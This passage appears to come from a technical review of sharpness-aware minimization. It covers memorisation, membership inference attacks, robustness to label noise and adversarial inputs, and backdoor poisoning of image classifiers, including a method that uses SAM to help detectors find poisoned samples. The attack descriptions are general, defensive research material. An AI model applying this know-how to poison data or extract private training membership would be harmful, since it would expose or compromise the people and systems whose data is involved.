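The smallest feature grows fastest at first, while the largest one shrinks. Later the middle feature grows fastest, and finally the largest. Under gradient descent, the growth rates would stay at 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16. In the simulation, the largest coefficient belongs first to the smallest feature, then to each larger feature in turn. Moon and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how far a minor feature's coefficient can exceed the major one's. For several choices of μ, the bound is a factor of more than ten.

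The order from minor to major occurs only when the starting weights are within an intermediate range. For these five features, the formulas imply that all the coefficients shrink to zero if the weights start below about 0.21. Above about 0.77, the largest feature grows fastest from the beginning. Simulations with many training examples, random starting weights and deeper diagonal networks show the same pattern, so it does not depend on the simplest assumptions of the theory.

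This resembles Springer and colleagues' account, because in both cases the ascent step weakens the dominant feature most. But their spiral is hard to learn because of its shape, while a minor feature in a diagonal network is as simple as a major one and only has smaller values. It is also doubtful that sequential amplification explains SAM's usual gain in accuracy, because the amplification acts early in training and fades as n grows, whereas Zhou and colleagues obtained nearly all of the gain by using SAM in the last few epochs.

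Moon and colleagues also looked for the effect in small convolutional networks, which they trained on 1,000 images of the digits 0 to 3. They used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the regions that most affect a network's answer. The maps highlighted the white digits after training with gradient descent and the black background after training with SAM. On photographs of house numbers, SAM's maps highlighted whichever was darker, the digits or their surroundings. With larger starting weights, the two methods became more alike on CIFAR-10 images.

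The maps agree with the theory if dark pixels count as minor features because their values are low. This is a weak test of whether SAM learns richer features. Black areas contain only zeros, so a filter in the first layer returns the same constant everywhere in them. The absence of a white stroke can still help to identify a digit, but a heat map that highlights the background does not show that the network has learned an additional pattern there.

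### Rare patterns and memorisation

A feature may also be hard to learn because few training images contain it. For example, a dataset may contain mostly orange tigers and only a few white ones. A network that learns to recognise only the orange tigers will classify nearly all the training images correctly, but it will misclassify new images of white tigers. A backdoor trigger is another pattern that appears in few images yet predicts their label.

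Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, examine such patterns through memorisation scores. The score of a training image is

P(correct if the image is in the training set) − P(correct if it is left out),

where the probabilities are over many training runs. If 60% of networks trained with a certain white tiger classify it correctly, but only 10% of those trained without it do, its score is 0.5. An ordinary orange tiger scores close to zero, because the other tigers are enough to classify it. An image with a wrong label can score close to 1, because nothing else in the data supports that label.

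On CIFAR-100, fewer images had a memorisation score near zero with SAM than with SGD, and the additional higher scores were spread fairly evenly over the rest of the range. If SAM mainly memorised noise, they should have been concentrated near 1. In the tiger class, the images that SAM memorised more than SGD did included close-ups of heads, tigers in water and groups of tigers. These images are unusual but correctly labelled, so learning them could help with similar test images.

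Kim and colleagues calculated the influence of each training image on each test image, which is the change in the probability of a correct answer when the training image is left out. They then used entropy to measure how evenly this influence was spread over the training images of the same class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the entropy would be ln 500, or about 6.2, if all of them had equal influence on a test image, and zero if one image had all the influence. Low entropy therefore identifies atypical test images that depend on a few similar training images, such as a white tiger with a near-duplicate in the training set.

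When the test images were sorted into five groups by entropy, SAM's advantage was concentrated in the most atypical group, and SGD was very slightly better in the most typical one. This is more specific evidence than average accuracy because it identifies the images on which SAM improves.

The comparison is weakened because Kim and colleagues trained the SAM networks themselves but took the SGD scores from an earlier public release by Feldman and Zhang. They followed Feldman and Zhang's procedure, but any remaining difference in the training set-up would also appear as a difference between SAM and SGD.

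### Membership privacy

Memorisation can reveal who or what was in a training set. In a membership inference attack, an attacker who can query a network tries to determine whether the network was trained on a particular example. With medical data, a correct answer could disclose that someone was a patient. In the simplest attack, the attacker guesses that an example was in the training set if the network's confidence on it exceeds a threshold.

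Kim and colleagues found that SAM improved generalisation but made such attacks easier. Better generalisation should make them harder, since a network that does equally well on training examples and new ones gives the attacker less information. The table shows test accuracy and the accuracy of the confidence attack, both in per cent. Guessing would give an attack accuracy of 50%.

| Dataset | Test accuracy: SGD | SAM | Attack accuracy: SGD | SAM |
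|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.0 | 96.7 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 81.6 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
| Purchase-100 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 66.8 | 67.3 |
| Texas-100 (medical) | 50.8 | 51.3 | 65.2 | 66.6 |
| EyePacs (medical) | 73.7 | 75.4 | 73.4 | 77.1 |

The increases are small but appear in nearly every combination of dataset and attack. They also appear with LiRA, a stronger attack that trains many other networks with and without the example and compares their outputs. At a threshold where it misclassified only 0.1% of outside examples as training data, LiRA identified 12.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images for SAM and 8.8% for SGD. On CIFAR-100, it identified 31.0% for SAM and 27.0% for SGD.

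Adaptive SAM gave similar results to SAM. Kim and colleagues also built an optimiser that, unlike SAM, seeks sharp minima. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the accuracy of the confidence attack to 59.7%, compared with 77.2% for SGD, but test accuracy fell to 76.1%. This makes a link between flatness and privacy more plausible, although an optimiser that fits the training data less well would also leak less information about it.

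Memorising unusual images is only one possible reason for the leak. Kim and colleagues also observed that SGD made a larger number of extremely confident predictions than SAM on images outside the training set, including some wrong predictions. An attacker with a threshold of about 0.92 would mistake these images for training images. The attacker therefore made fewer mistakes with SAM, which would increase the risk even if SAM did not memorise anything more.

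They support this second explanation with a theorem about linear models that fit their training data exactly. It compares two solutions. The one that stands for SGD has the smallest ‖θ‖², where θ holds the model's weights. The one that stands for SAM has the smallest

‖θ‖² + η θᵀΣθ,

where Σ is the covariance of the inputs and η is a small positive number. The theorem states that the SAM solution has less variable outputs on new data, which makes the attack more accurate at any threshold.

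But θᵀΣθ is the variance of those outputs. The second solution has a lower variance because its definition penalises variance, and the theorem assumes this penalty rather than deriving it from SAM's updates. A proof by Moon and colleagues makes the assumption harder to accept. It shows that a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss eventually reaches the same direction under SAM as under gradient descent, whatever the value of ρ. The evidence for the privacy risk, which comes from attacks on trained networks, is therefore stronger than the theorem's evidence for its cause.

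### Can features be richer and lower in rank?

Kim and colleagues describe a tension between studies that find SAM favours diverse features, such as Springer and colleagues', and studies that find it favours simple ones, such as Andriushchenko and colleagues' work on feature rank. The two findings need not conflict, because a layer's activations can vary in fewer directions and still represent several features clearly.

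Suppose that in one network, 90% of a layer's variance lies in a direction for bird type, 0.55% in a direction for background, and 1.05% in each of nine other directions. It takes ten directions to reach 99% of the variance, so the feature rank is 10, and the background direction is not among them. In another network, bird type has 60% of the variance, background has 39.5% and the remaining 0.5% is noise. Its feature rank is 2, yet it may well represent the background more clearly.

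Andriushchenko and colleagues found the lower ranks in ResNet-18's third group of layers, not its last. Springer and colleagues probed the final representation, after the last group. Their ResNet-18 networks also started from ImageNet weights and were then trained on other datasets, so neither set of measurements can be used to predict the other.

In the worked case of a diagonal network, ℓ∞-SAM keeps the minor feature and sets the major one to zero, leaving fewer features than gradient descent would. SAM can therefore favour neglected features without making the learned features more diverse. To test whether ordinary networks gain diversity and lose rank together, researchers would need to measure both in the same layers as ρ increases, using data with labels for several features.

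## Robustness to wrong labels and adversarial inputs

SAM makes networks more robust to wrong labels in the training data and to adversarial inputs, which are images altered to fool a trained network. The reasons differ, so a gain in one kind of robustness does not imply a gain in the other.

### Correct labels first, wrong labels later

Suppose 30% of the CIFAR-10 training images have a random wrong label. A large network can eventually learn every label, including the wrong ones, but it learns mostly correct ones first. Correctly labelled cat images share features, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up. The mislabelled cat images are spread over the nine other classes, and their gradients partly cancel.

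As the network learns the correctly labelled images, their gradients shrink. The mislabelled images still have a high loss, so their gradients start to dominate, and the network memorises them. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images usually peaks partway through training and then falls.

In *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan compare methods by their best test accuracy at any point in training. The training loss is still far from its minimum at that peak, so the flatness of the final minimum does not obviously explain SAM's robustness to label noise.

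A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels reached a best test accuracy of 69.5% with SAM and 52.5% with SGD. The version of SAM used here computes a separate ascent point for every image, with ρ = 0.01. Both accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, partly because the training used no data augmentation. SAM also led by 8 points when all the labels were correct, so perhaps half of the 17-point gain is not specific to wrong labels.

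The advantage also appeared on Tiny ImageNet with 30% wrong labels and on a dataset of flower photographs with 20%. On CIFAR-10 it grew with the number of training images, and raising SGD's learning rate did not close the gap. To stop training at the peak, a developer would need some correctly labelled images to detect it.

### More weight for correctly labelled images

The gradient from a single image is the product of two factors. For two classes, with label t = +1 or −1, the downhill direction is

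−∇ℓ = t · λ · ∇f.

The factor λ is the probability the network gives to the class other than the label, as in Springer and colleagues' analysis. The other factor, ∇f, is the network's Jacobian, which describes how the output changes with each weight.

In a linear model, f(x) = w·x, the Jacobian is x itself. It does not depend on the weights, so SAM can only change λ. Moving to an image's own ascent point lowers t f(x) by ρ‖x‖. If that amount is 1, the effect on two images of equal length is as follows:

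| | t f(x) | λ at the current weights | λ at the ascent point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, well fitted | 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 |
| Wrong label, not yet fitted | −3 | 0.953 | 0.982 |

The correctly labelled image has about a twentieth of the mislabelled image's influence under SGD and about an eighth under SAM. Correct labels therefore keep influencing training for longer under SAM.

Baek and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 1,000 coordinates, only one of which carried information about the class. With 40% wrong labels, the best test accuracy rose steadily as ρ increased from 0 to 0.18. If ρ is extremely large, every λ is close to 1, and each step adds the average of t·x over the training set. The contributions from correctly and wrongly labelled examples partly cancel, leaving 60% − 40% = 20% of the useful signal. The random coordinates average out as the dataset grows,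 so the model approaches the best possible classifier.

Full-batch SAM, which uses one ascent point for all the images, lacks this effect. It gave little benefit on the artificial data unless ρ was very large (100,000 in one run). With a large ρ, it ended with a smaller Hessian trace but lower test accuracy. Flatness, measured by the trace, did not correlate with accuracy in these runs.

### The Jacobian matters more in deep networks

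In a deep network, computing the gradient at the ascent point changes both λ and the Jacobian. To separate their effects, Baek and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with one factor computed at the ascent point and the other at the current weights.

| Training method | Best test accuracy (%), 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|
| SGD | 52.5 |
| λ from the ascent point | 54.1 |
| Jacobian from the ascent point | 69.2 |
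| Both from the ascent point (SAM) | 69.5 |
| SGD with penalties on the last layer | 60.8 |

SAM gave relatively more weight to correctly labelled images in this network, but nearly all of the gain came from its effect on the Jacobian.

A two-layer linear network shows what changing the Jacobian does. Let z = Wx be the activations and f = v·z the output. With the Jacobian taken from the ascent point, the updates are

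W ← W + ηλ(t v − ρz/J)xᵀ

v ← v + ηλ(t z − ρ‖x‖²v/J),

where J is the length of ∇f. The first term in each bracket is SGD's step. The second shrinks the activations z in the first update and the last-layer weights v in the second. Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar term that lowers pre-activations in their ReLU network. In ResNet-18, too, SAM reduced the size of both the final activations and the last-layer weights.

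Smaller activations and weights keep the network's outputs small, which prevents the loss on correctly labelled images from falling to almost zero. If the score for the labelled class in a ten-class problem can differ from the other scores by at most 3, the loss on an image stays between 0.37 and 5.2. With a limit of 10, the range is 0.0004 to 12.2, so a well-fitted image can contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

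The last row of the table shows a test of this explanation, which added penalties on the final activations and last-layer weights to SGD. These penalties recovered about half of SAM's gain. With correct labels they added only about 1 point, compared with SAM's 8, so the last layer cannot be the whole explanation.

*Understanding SAM's Robustness to Noisy Labels through Gradient Down-weighting* (2024) reports that SAM makes many individual elements of the gradient smaller than SGD would, especially those that help to fit wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 50% label noise, a SAM-trained network had memorised about 30% of the wrong labels by the end of training. When the researchers restored the reduced elements to their SGD values, the share rose to nearly 80%.

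That experiment is evidence that the smaller gradient elements play a role, but restoring them also makes each step longer, which could itself speed up memorisation. The result is also compatible with the Jacobian explanation. Each gradient element is a product of the two factors, so a change in the Jacobian could be why the elements are smaller.

### Attacks on the input

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. An attacker who has the weights can find one by following the gradient of the loss uphill, much as SAM finds its ascent point. The attacker changes the pixels instead of the weights.

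The attack radius ε limits how much an attack can change an image. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each pixel value can change by at most ε. Under an ℓ2 limit, the Euclidean length of the whole change is at most ε. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one step on the usual 256-level scale. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, changes the image in several small steps that increase the network's loss, and projects the result back into the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under attack.

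The usual defence is adversarial training, which attacks the training images at every step and trains on the results:

min over w of [ max L(w; x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ].

Adversarial training has the same objective as SAM, except that it perturbs the image instead of the weights. With ten PGD steps per update, it takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary training, whereas SAM takes twice as much.

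### How a weight change can mimic an input change

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, explain the connection with one linear layer, z = Wx. Changing the input by δ adds Wδ to the output, and changing the weights by E adds Ex. The two effects are equal if

E = Wδxᵀ/‖x‖².

For example, let the weights be W = (1, 2) and the input be x = (3, 4), so the output is 11. Lowering the second input by 0.1 reduces the output to 10.8. Lowering the weights by 0.024 and 0.032 with the input fixed has the same effect. If the later layers tolerate every weight change of length up to 0.1 on this input, they also tolerate every input change of length up to about 0.22, because both sets of changes produce the same range of outputs.

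The match is weaker in practice because E depends on x. An attacker chooses a separate change for each image, but SAM normally uses one weight change for each batch. A weight change that greatly raises the loss on one image may barely affect the batch's average loss.

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, extend the correspondence to non-linear networks. To first order, some weight change of length at most

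ε · σₓ/σ_w

can reproduce any input change of length ε. Here σₓ is the most that the output can respond to a unit change in the input, and σ_w is the least that it responds to a unit change in the weights, with the ratio taken for the worst training image. If σₓ is 10 and σ_w is 1, tolerance to weight changes of length 0.1 guarantees tolerance only to input changes of length 0.01. A network that is very sensitive to its input can thus be flat and still have almost no guaranteed robustness.

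Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, compare the two methods in a simple linear classifier. One feature equals the label with probability p, and small input changes cannot flip it. Another n features each have only a weak average link, η, to the label, and an attacker can cancel it. Ordinary training gives the robust feature a weight of

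ln(p/(1 − p))/(2η),

relative to a weight of 1 for each weak feature. Adversarial training multiplies this by η/(η − ε), and SAM by about 1 + ⅔ε², where ε is now the size of the weight change. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, adversarial training doubles the weight and SAM raises it by 0.17%. The two values of ε are in different units, but the model gives little reason to expect a large effect from SAM. The published proof also drops a factor of 1/(2n) from an exponent. Restoring it gives 1 + ε²/(3n), which is smaller still.

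### SAM compared with adversarial training

Wei and colleagues trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 with SGD, SAM or adversarial training, then attacked each with ten-step PGD. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | Clean | ℓ∞, 1/255 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | ℓ2, 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 | 51.7 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6 | 45.1 | 9.4 | 56.3 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 | 64.4 |
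| Adversarial, ℓ2, 16/255 | 94.5 | 82.2 | 61.7 | 84.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 2/255 | 92.8 | 87.4 | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 80.8 |

SAM improves robust accuracy without reducing clean accuracy, and larger SAM radii help more. But the attacks tested are very weak. An ℓ2 change of 32/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by about 0.6 of a brightness step (1/255). When the ℓ∞ limit rises from one step to two, the accuracy of the best SAM network falls from 56.1% to 15.6%. It cannot be higher at 8/255, a common setting for adversarial training, because a larger limit includes all the smaller changes.

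Wei and colleagues suggest using SAM instead of adversarial training when clean accuracy must not fall, because SAM needs less computation. Their CIFAR-10 results weaken this argument. Mild adversarial training gave clean accuracy within 0.2 points of SAM with ρ = 0.4, and about four times SAM's accuracy under the two-step attack. SAM's remaining advantage on CIFAR-10 is mainly the smaller amount of computation.

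The trade-off is clearer on CIFAR-100. The same mild adversarial training reached 74.8% clean accuracy and 31.4% accuracy under the two-step attack, while SAM with ρ = 0.4 reached 78.7% and 6.5%.

PGD can overestimate robustness if it fails to find adversarial inputs that exist. Zhang, He and colleagues therefore also used AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks, including one that needs no gradients. These are the results with an ℓ2 limit of 32/255:

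| Training method | CIFAR-10: clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 94.5 | 31.7 | 76.5 | 11.4 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 51.8 | 78.7 | 25.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 58.3 | 52.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2, 128/255 | 89.2 | 84.8 | 64.2 | 57.5 |

The gain therefore holds under a stronger attack at the same small radius. The paper opens with a larger improvement on CIFAR-100, from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the 3.4% is for a network trained with Adam. The gain over SGD is 14 points.

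Some other gains are smaller. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose only from 39.6% to 42.0%. Under Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels without using gradients, the 18-layer network's accuracy rose from 10.0% to 14.3%, while ℓ2 adversarial training reached 32.0%. The paper also reports two AutoAttack results for SAM with ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, 47.8% and 57.8%, and only the lower one is consistent with the results for neighbouring values of ρ.

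Neither paper tests an attack designed for SAM-trained networks. This matters less than it would for a defence that filters or randomises inputs, because SAM produces an ordinary network with no extra mechanism to bypass. It is also a less serious limitation than the small attack radius.

Adding adversarial weight perturbation to adversarial training can help. In the comparison by Zhang, He and colleagues, adding it to ℓ2 adversarial training raised AutoAttack accuracy from 84.8% to 86.3% and clean accuracy from 89.2% to 89.7%. With ℓ∞ training, it raised accuracy under attack by 0.6 percentage points but lowered clean accuracy from 84.5% to 82.0%.

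### Flat networks remain easy to fool

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, show why low sharpness does not rule out adversarial inputs. They measure the sharpness of the last layer at a single image, multiplying the trace of the Hessian by the squared size of the weights to limit the effect of rescaling. For cross-entropy loss, this equals

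κ = ‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ),

where w stands for the last-layer weights, φ for the activations that enter that layer, and ŷⱼ for the probability of class j.

The last factor depends on confidence. With two classes, it is 0.5 when the probabilities are 50% each, 0.18 at 90% and 10%, and 0.02 at 99% and 1%. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so a confident mistake can be as flat as a confident correct answer.

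Walter and colleagues then measured sharpness (κ) during ten-step PGD attacks on ResNet-18, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Sharpness rose and peaked when the predicted class changed, then fell almost to zero as the attack continued, while the loss stayed high. The adversarial images ended in flat regions where the network was confidently wrong. The same pattern appeared in three other architectures and on CIFAR-100.

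Flatness does limit how quickly the loss can rise near an image. For an input change of length δ, their bound on the increase is

δ²L²κ/(2r²) + a term proportional to δ³.

L limits how strongly the activations φ respond to the input, and r is their minimum length. A smaller κ shrinks the first term but leaves L and the cubic term unchanged, so the guarantee extends only a finite distance even if κ is zero.

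They also changed the sharpness of trained networks directly by multiplying the last-layer weights by factors between 0.25 and 50. A larger factor makes the network more confident and its loss flatter. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant along much of an attack's path and then rose sharply. But multiplying all the class scores by the same number does not change which is highest, so the same images fool the network however flat the loss becomes.

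These networks were trained with SGD, and the scaling made their outputs larger, whereas SAM's penalty terms make outputs smaller. The experiment therefore does not contradict SAM's gains against weak attacks, but it does show that flatness alone does not guarantee robustness.

Yoo and Yoon studied networks that reached flatter minima through data augmentation instead of SAM. On CIFAR-10, an augmentation method called PixMix reduced one sharpness measure from 1.01 to 0.37. The error rate under an ℓ2 PGD attack fell from 77.7% to 65.2%, but under an ℓ∞ attack it rose from 98.5% to 99.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, PixMix also led to flatter minima, but the ℓ2 error rose from 57.9% to 63.6%. Augmentation changes the training images as well as the flatness, so something other than flatness may have caused the ℓ2 improvement on CIFAR-10.

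Research on adversarial training sometimes uses "flatness" to mean that the loss on adversarial inputs changes little when the weights move, as in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021). SAM flattens the loss on ordinary training images, so a link between robustness and flatness on adversarial inputs would not automatically apply to it.

### Why a backdoor is a different problem

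An adversarial attacker searches for an input change after training, whereas a backdoor attacker chooses a trigger before training and the network learns to respond to it. The trigger can also be large. A 3-by-3 white patch on a black corner has an ℓ2 length of about 5.2, roughly 40 times the 32/255 limit at which SAM's gains survived AutoAttack, so those gains are no reason to expect a SAM-trained network to ignore the patch.

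SAM's robustness to random wrong labels does not extend to backdoor attacks either. In the CIFAR-10 example, all 2,500 poisoned images have the same patch and the label "airplane". Their gradients can add up as gradients from correct labels do, so the network may learn the trigger early. If it does, the extra weight SAM gives to images the network already fits would help preserve the backdoor. Clean-label attacks use no wrong labels, so robustness to wrong labels does not help against them.

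A flat loss also does not show that a network is free of backdoors. A backdoored network can be highly confident in its wrong answer for a triggered image, and κ is then small. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, report that ordinary sharpness measures and test accuracy can both fail to detect backdoored models.

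## Training on poisoned data to make the poisoned samples detectable

Many detectors of poisoned samples start by training a network on the suspect data. In the CIFAR-10 example, the network classifies both an ordinary airplane and a patched cat as "airplane", but relies on different features for each. The two kinds of image therefore tend to produce different activations in the last layers, and the detector looks for the unusual group without knowing the trigger.

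These detectors become unreliable when the backdoor is weak because the attacker poisoned few images or used a faint trigger. The defender has never seen the trigger, so they cannot make it more visible or add more poisoned images, but they can choose the training method. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the disposable network with SAM to strengthen its backdoor.

### Measuring the strength of a backdoor

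Trigger-activated change (TAC) measures how much a neuron responds to the trigger. For neuron j and n clean images, it is

TACⱼ = (1/n) Σ ‖hⱼ(xᵢ with the trigger) − hⱼ(xᵢ)‖,

where hⱼ is the neuron's activation. In a convolutional layer, a "neuron" here means a channel, which applies one filter across the whole image and returns a grid of values. The bars then stand for the length of the difference between two grids.

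Suppose a neuron's activations on three clean images are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, and adding the patch changes them to 3.1, 3.3 and 3.0. Its TAC is about 2.9, so it is a backdoor neuron. The activations of a neuron that responds to fur might go from 2.0, 0.1 and 1.5 to 1.9, 0.1 and 1.4, which gives a TAC of about 0.07.

Only someone who has the trigger can calculate TAC, so it is a tool for researchers who planted the backdoor themselves. *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness* (2022) offers a substitute, the channel's Lipschitz constant, which needs only the network's weights. This constant is an upper limit on how fast a channel's output can change as its input changes, and the paper reports that it correlates strongly with TAC.

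Across a range of attacks, Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation between the strength of the backdoor effect and detector performance. The correlation alone does not show that strengthening a backdoor would improve detection, because attacks with a strong effect might be easier to detect for another reason. Training with SAM tests this more directly because the images and the trigger stay the same.

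### Three stages

The method adds two steps to an existing detector:

1. Train a network on the whole suspect dataset with SAM. The main experiments use ResNet-18 and ρ = 0.1.
2. Run every training image through the network and rescale the resulting features. This compresses them and reduces the noise in the features of clean samples.
3. Give the rescaled features to the detector, which flags some of the images.

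The defender then removes the flagged images and trains the final network on the rest. Ordinary detection already requires training two networks, a disposable one and the final one. Using SAM to train the disposable network doubles the computation for that run, so the total rises by about half.

Zhang and colleagues tested five detectors, which look for poisoned samples in different ways:

- Activation clustering splits the images of each class into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect.
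- Spectral Signatures finds the direction in which the features of a class vary most and flags the images furthest along it.
- Spectre also looks for outliers, but first estimates the normal spread of the features with statistics that a minority of poisoned samples cannot distort much.
- SCAn tests whether the images of a class look like a mixture of two groups.
- Beatrix multiplies pairs of activations together and compares the products with those of images known to be clean.

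The ten attacks include BadNets and Blended. SSBA gives each image its own nearly invisible trigger, LF uses a smooth, low-frequency pattern, and WaNet slightly warps the image. TrojanNN uses a trigger optimised to excite particular neurons, while TaCT's trigger works only on images from certain classes. Adap-Blend is designed to keep the activations of poisoned and clean samples close together. LC is a clean-label attack. In BadNets-A2A ("all-to-all"), a patched image gets the label of the next class, so a patched airplane is labelled as an automobile.

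### Results for ten attacks

The table gives true positive rates in per cent on CIFAR-10, at a poisoning ratio of 5%. The first figure in each cell is for ordinary training and the second is for SAM with rescaled features. The last two rows are averages over the ten attacks.

| Attack | Spectre | SCAn | Spectral Signatures | Activation clustering | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 51.1 → 88.4 | 96.0 → 95.2 | 70.8 → 92.3 | 96.8 → 95.4 | 56.6 → 98.8 |
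| Blended | 29.9 → 59.7 | 99.2 → 98.7 | 32.9 → 94.6 | 2.3 → 98.8 | 5.0 → 99.8 |
| SSBA | 36.6 → 72.8 | 93.9 → 96.5 | 80.4 → 89.9 | 99.3 → 96.5 | 16.8 → 98.9 |
| LF | 32.0 → 54.1 | 94.1 → 96.1 | 68.2 → 86.5 | 95.6 → 96.1 | 2.4 → 98.8 |
| Adap-Blend | 24.1 → 65.9 | 92.5 → 97.3 | 20.2 → 91.0 | 1.5 → 97.1 | 6.2 → 99.9 |
| LC | 17.0 → 41.7 | 100.0 → 99.9 | 40.5 → 47.8 | 0.0 → 100.0 | 2.2 → 99.9 |
| TaCT | 36.1 → 78.6 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 42.3 → 46.4 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 13.4 → 100.0 |
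| TrojanNN | 30.2 → 62.4 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 63.4 → 97.2 | 99.9 → 100.0 | 4.6 → 100.0 |
| WaNet | 66.4 → 97.7 | 66.3 → 90.1 | 71.1 → 86.0 | 85.1 → 90.1 | 1.2 → 95.5 |
| BadNets-A2A | 99.5 → 99.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 99.4 → 99.4 | 97.8 → 96.1 | 27.3 → 99.2 |
| Average | 42.3 → 72.1 | 84.2 → 87.4 | 58.9 → 83.1 | 67.8 → 97.0 | 13.6 → 99.1 |
| Average false positive rate | 6.0 → 4.2 | 1.1 → 1.1 | 3.7 → 2.4 | 3.2 → 7.2 | 5.0 → 2.7 |

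The true positive rate rose in 39 of the 50 combinations and fell in six, by at most 2.8 points. The average gains for the five detectors, in the order of the columns, were 29.8, 3.2, 24.2, 29.2 and 85.5 points. The overall average was 34.4 points, which is the headline figure in the 2024 version of the paper, while the 2026 conference version reports 34.3.

Half of this gain comes from Beatrix, and the average gain over the other four detectors is 21.6 points. Beatrix did not work in this setting at baseline. For the Blended attack, it flagged 5% of the poisoned images and 5% of the clean ones, no better than random flagging. For WaNet, LC and LF, it was less likely to flag a poisoned image than a clean one.

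For Blended, Beatrix without SAM finds 125 of the 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flags 2,375 of the 47,500 clean ones. With SAM and rescaling, it finds 2,495 poisoned images, leaving five in the data, and wrongly flags about 710 clean ones. The share of flagged images that are poisoned rises from 5% to 78%.

The gains of the other detectors are also uneven. Activation clustering's whole average gain comes from Blended, Adap-Blend and LC, where it had found almost nothing before. Its results for the other seven attacks barely changed on average. Three quarters of SCAn's small gain comes from WaNet. SCAn has to identify a single target label, so it cannot detect the all-to-all attack with either training method.

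Spectral Signatures flags about 2,900 images for BadNets with or without SAM. SAM improves the ranking, so more of the flagged images are poisoned and fewer are clean. This raises the true positive rate and lowers the false positive rate.

A detector with a high true positive rate may still miss enough poisoned images to create a backdoor. When Zhang and colleagues poisoned only 0.1% of the data, or 50 images, the attacks had an average success rate of 31.8%. To leave at most 50 of the 2,500 poisoned images, a detector needs a true positive rate of at least 98%. Nine of the 50 combinations reach that rate without SAM and 19 with it; nine of those 19 use Beatrix. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the images that a detector misses are not a random sample.

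### Separating SAM from the rescaling

In the main comparison, only the SAM networks have rescaled features, so two things change at once. Zhang and colleagues also tested SAM and rescaling separately, using two detectors and two attacks. The table gives true positive rates in per cent, with false positive rates in brackets.

| Detector and attack | Neither | Rescaling only | SAM only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
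| Spectral Signatures, BadNets | 70.8 (2.4) | 72.8 (1.2) | 86.0 (0.6) | 92.3 (1.2) |
| Spectral Signatures, Blended | 32.9 (4.4) | 60.4 (1.9) | 90.6 (0.3) | 94.6 (1.1) |
| Beatrix, BadNets | 56.6 (5.0) | 67.0 (5.0) | 98.4 (5.0) | 98.8 (0.5) |
| Beatrix, Blended | 5.0 (5.0) | 27.1 (5.0) | 79.8 (5.0) | 99.8 (1.5) |

SAM alone raises the true positive rate by an average of 47 percentage points in these four cases, rescaling alone by 16, and both together by 55, so SAM accounts for most of the improvement in detection. But with Beatrix, neither change reduces false alarms by itself. Using both reduces them from 2,375 to about 710 in the Blended case. With Spectral Signatures, adding rescaling to SAM slightly increases false alarms. In the Blended case, this addition finds 100 more poisoned images but wrongly flags about 380 more clean ones.

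The choice of radius, ρ, seems less critical. Zhang and colleagues varied it for five attacks and four detectors and found that detection was good over a broad range. A small radius may not strengthen the backdoor enough, which is why Beatrix did poorly against SSBA and TrojanNN. A very large radius can damage the features of both clean and poisoned images.

### False alarms, low poisoning ratios and clean reference images

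SAM raised activation clustering's average false positive rate from 3.2% to 7.2%. Results worsened most where the detector had already worked well. For BadNets, the number of clean images it wrongly flagged rose from about 50 to about 6,300, and it found 35 fewer poisoned images. For SSBA, the number of wrongly flagged clean images rose from about 1,600 to 7,700, and it again found slightly fewer poisoned images.

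The airplane class has only about 4,750 clean images left after the attack, so it cannot account for all 6,300 false alarms. The detector must also have flagged clusters in classes that contain no patched images. SAM can separate the clean images of a class into more distinct groups, such as close-up and distant photographs of cats, and activation clustering might wrongly flag one of these groups as poisoned. Zhang and colleagues' results are compatible with this explanation but do not test it.

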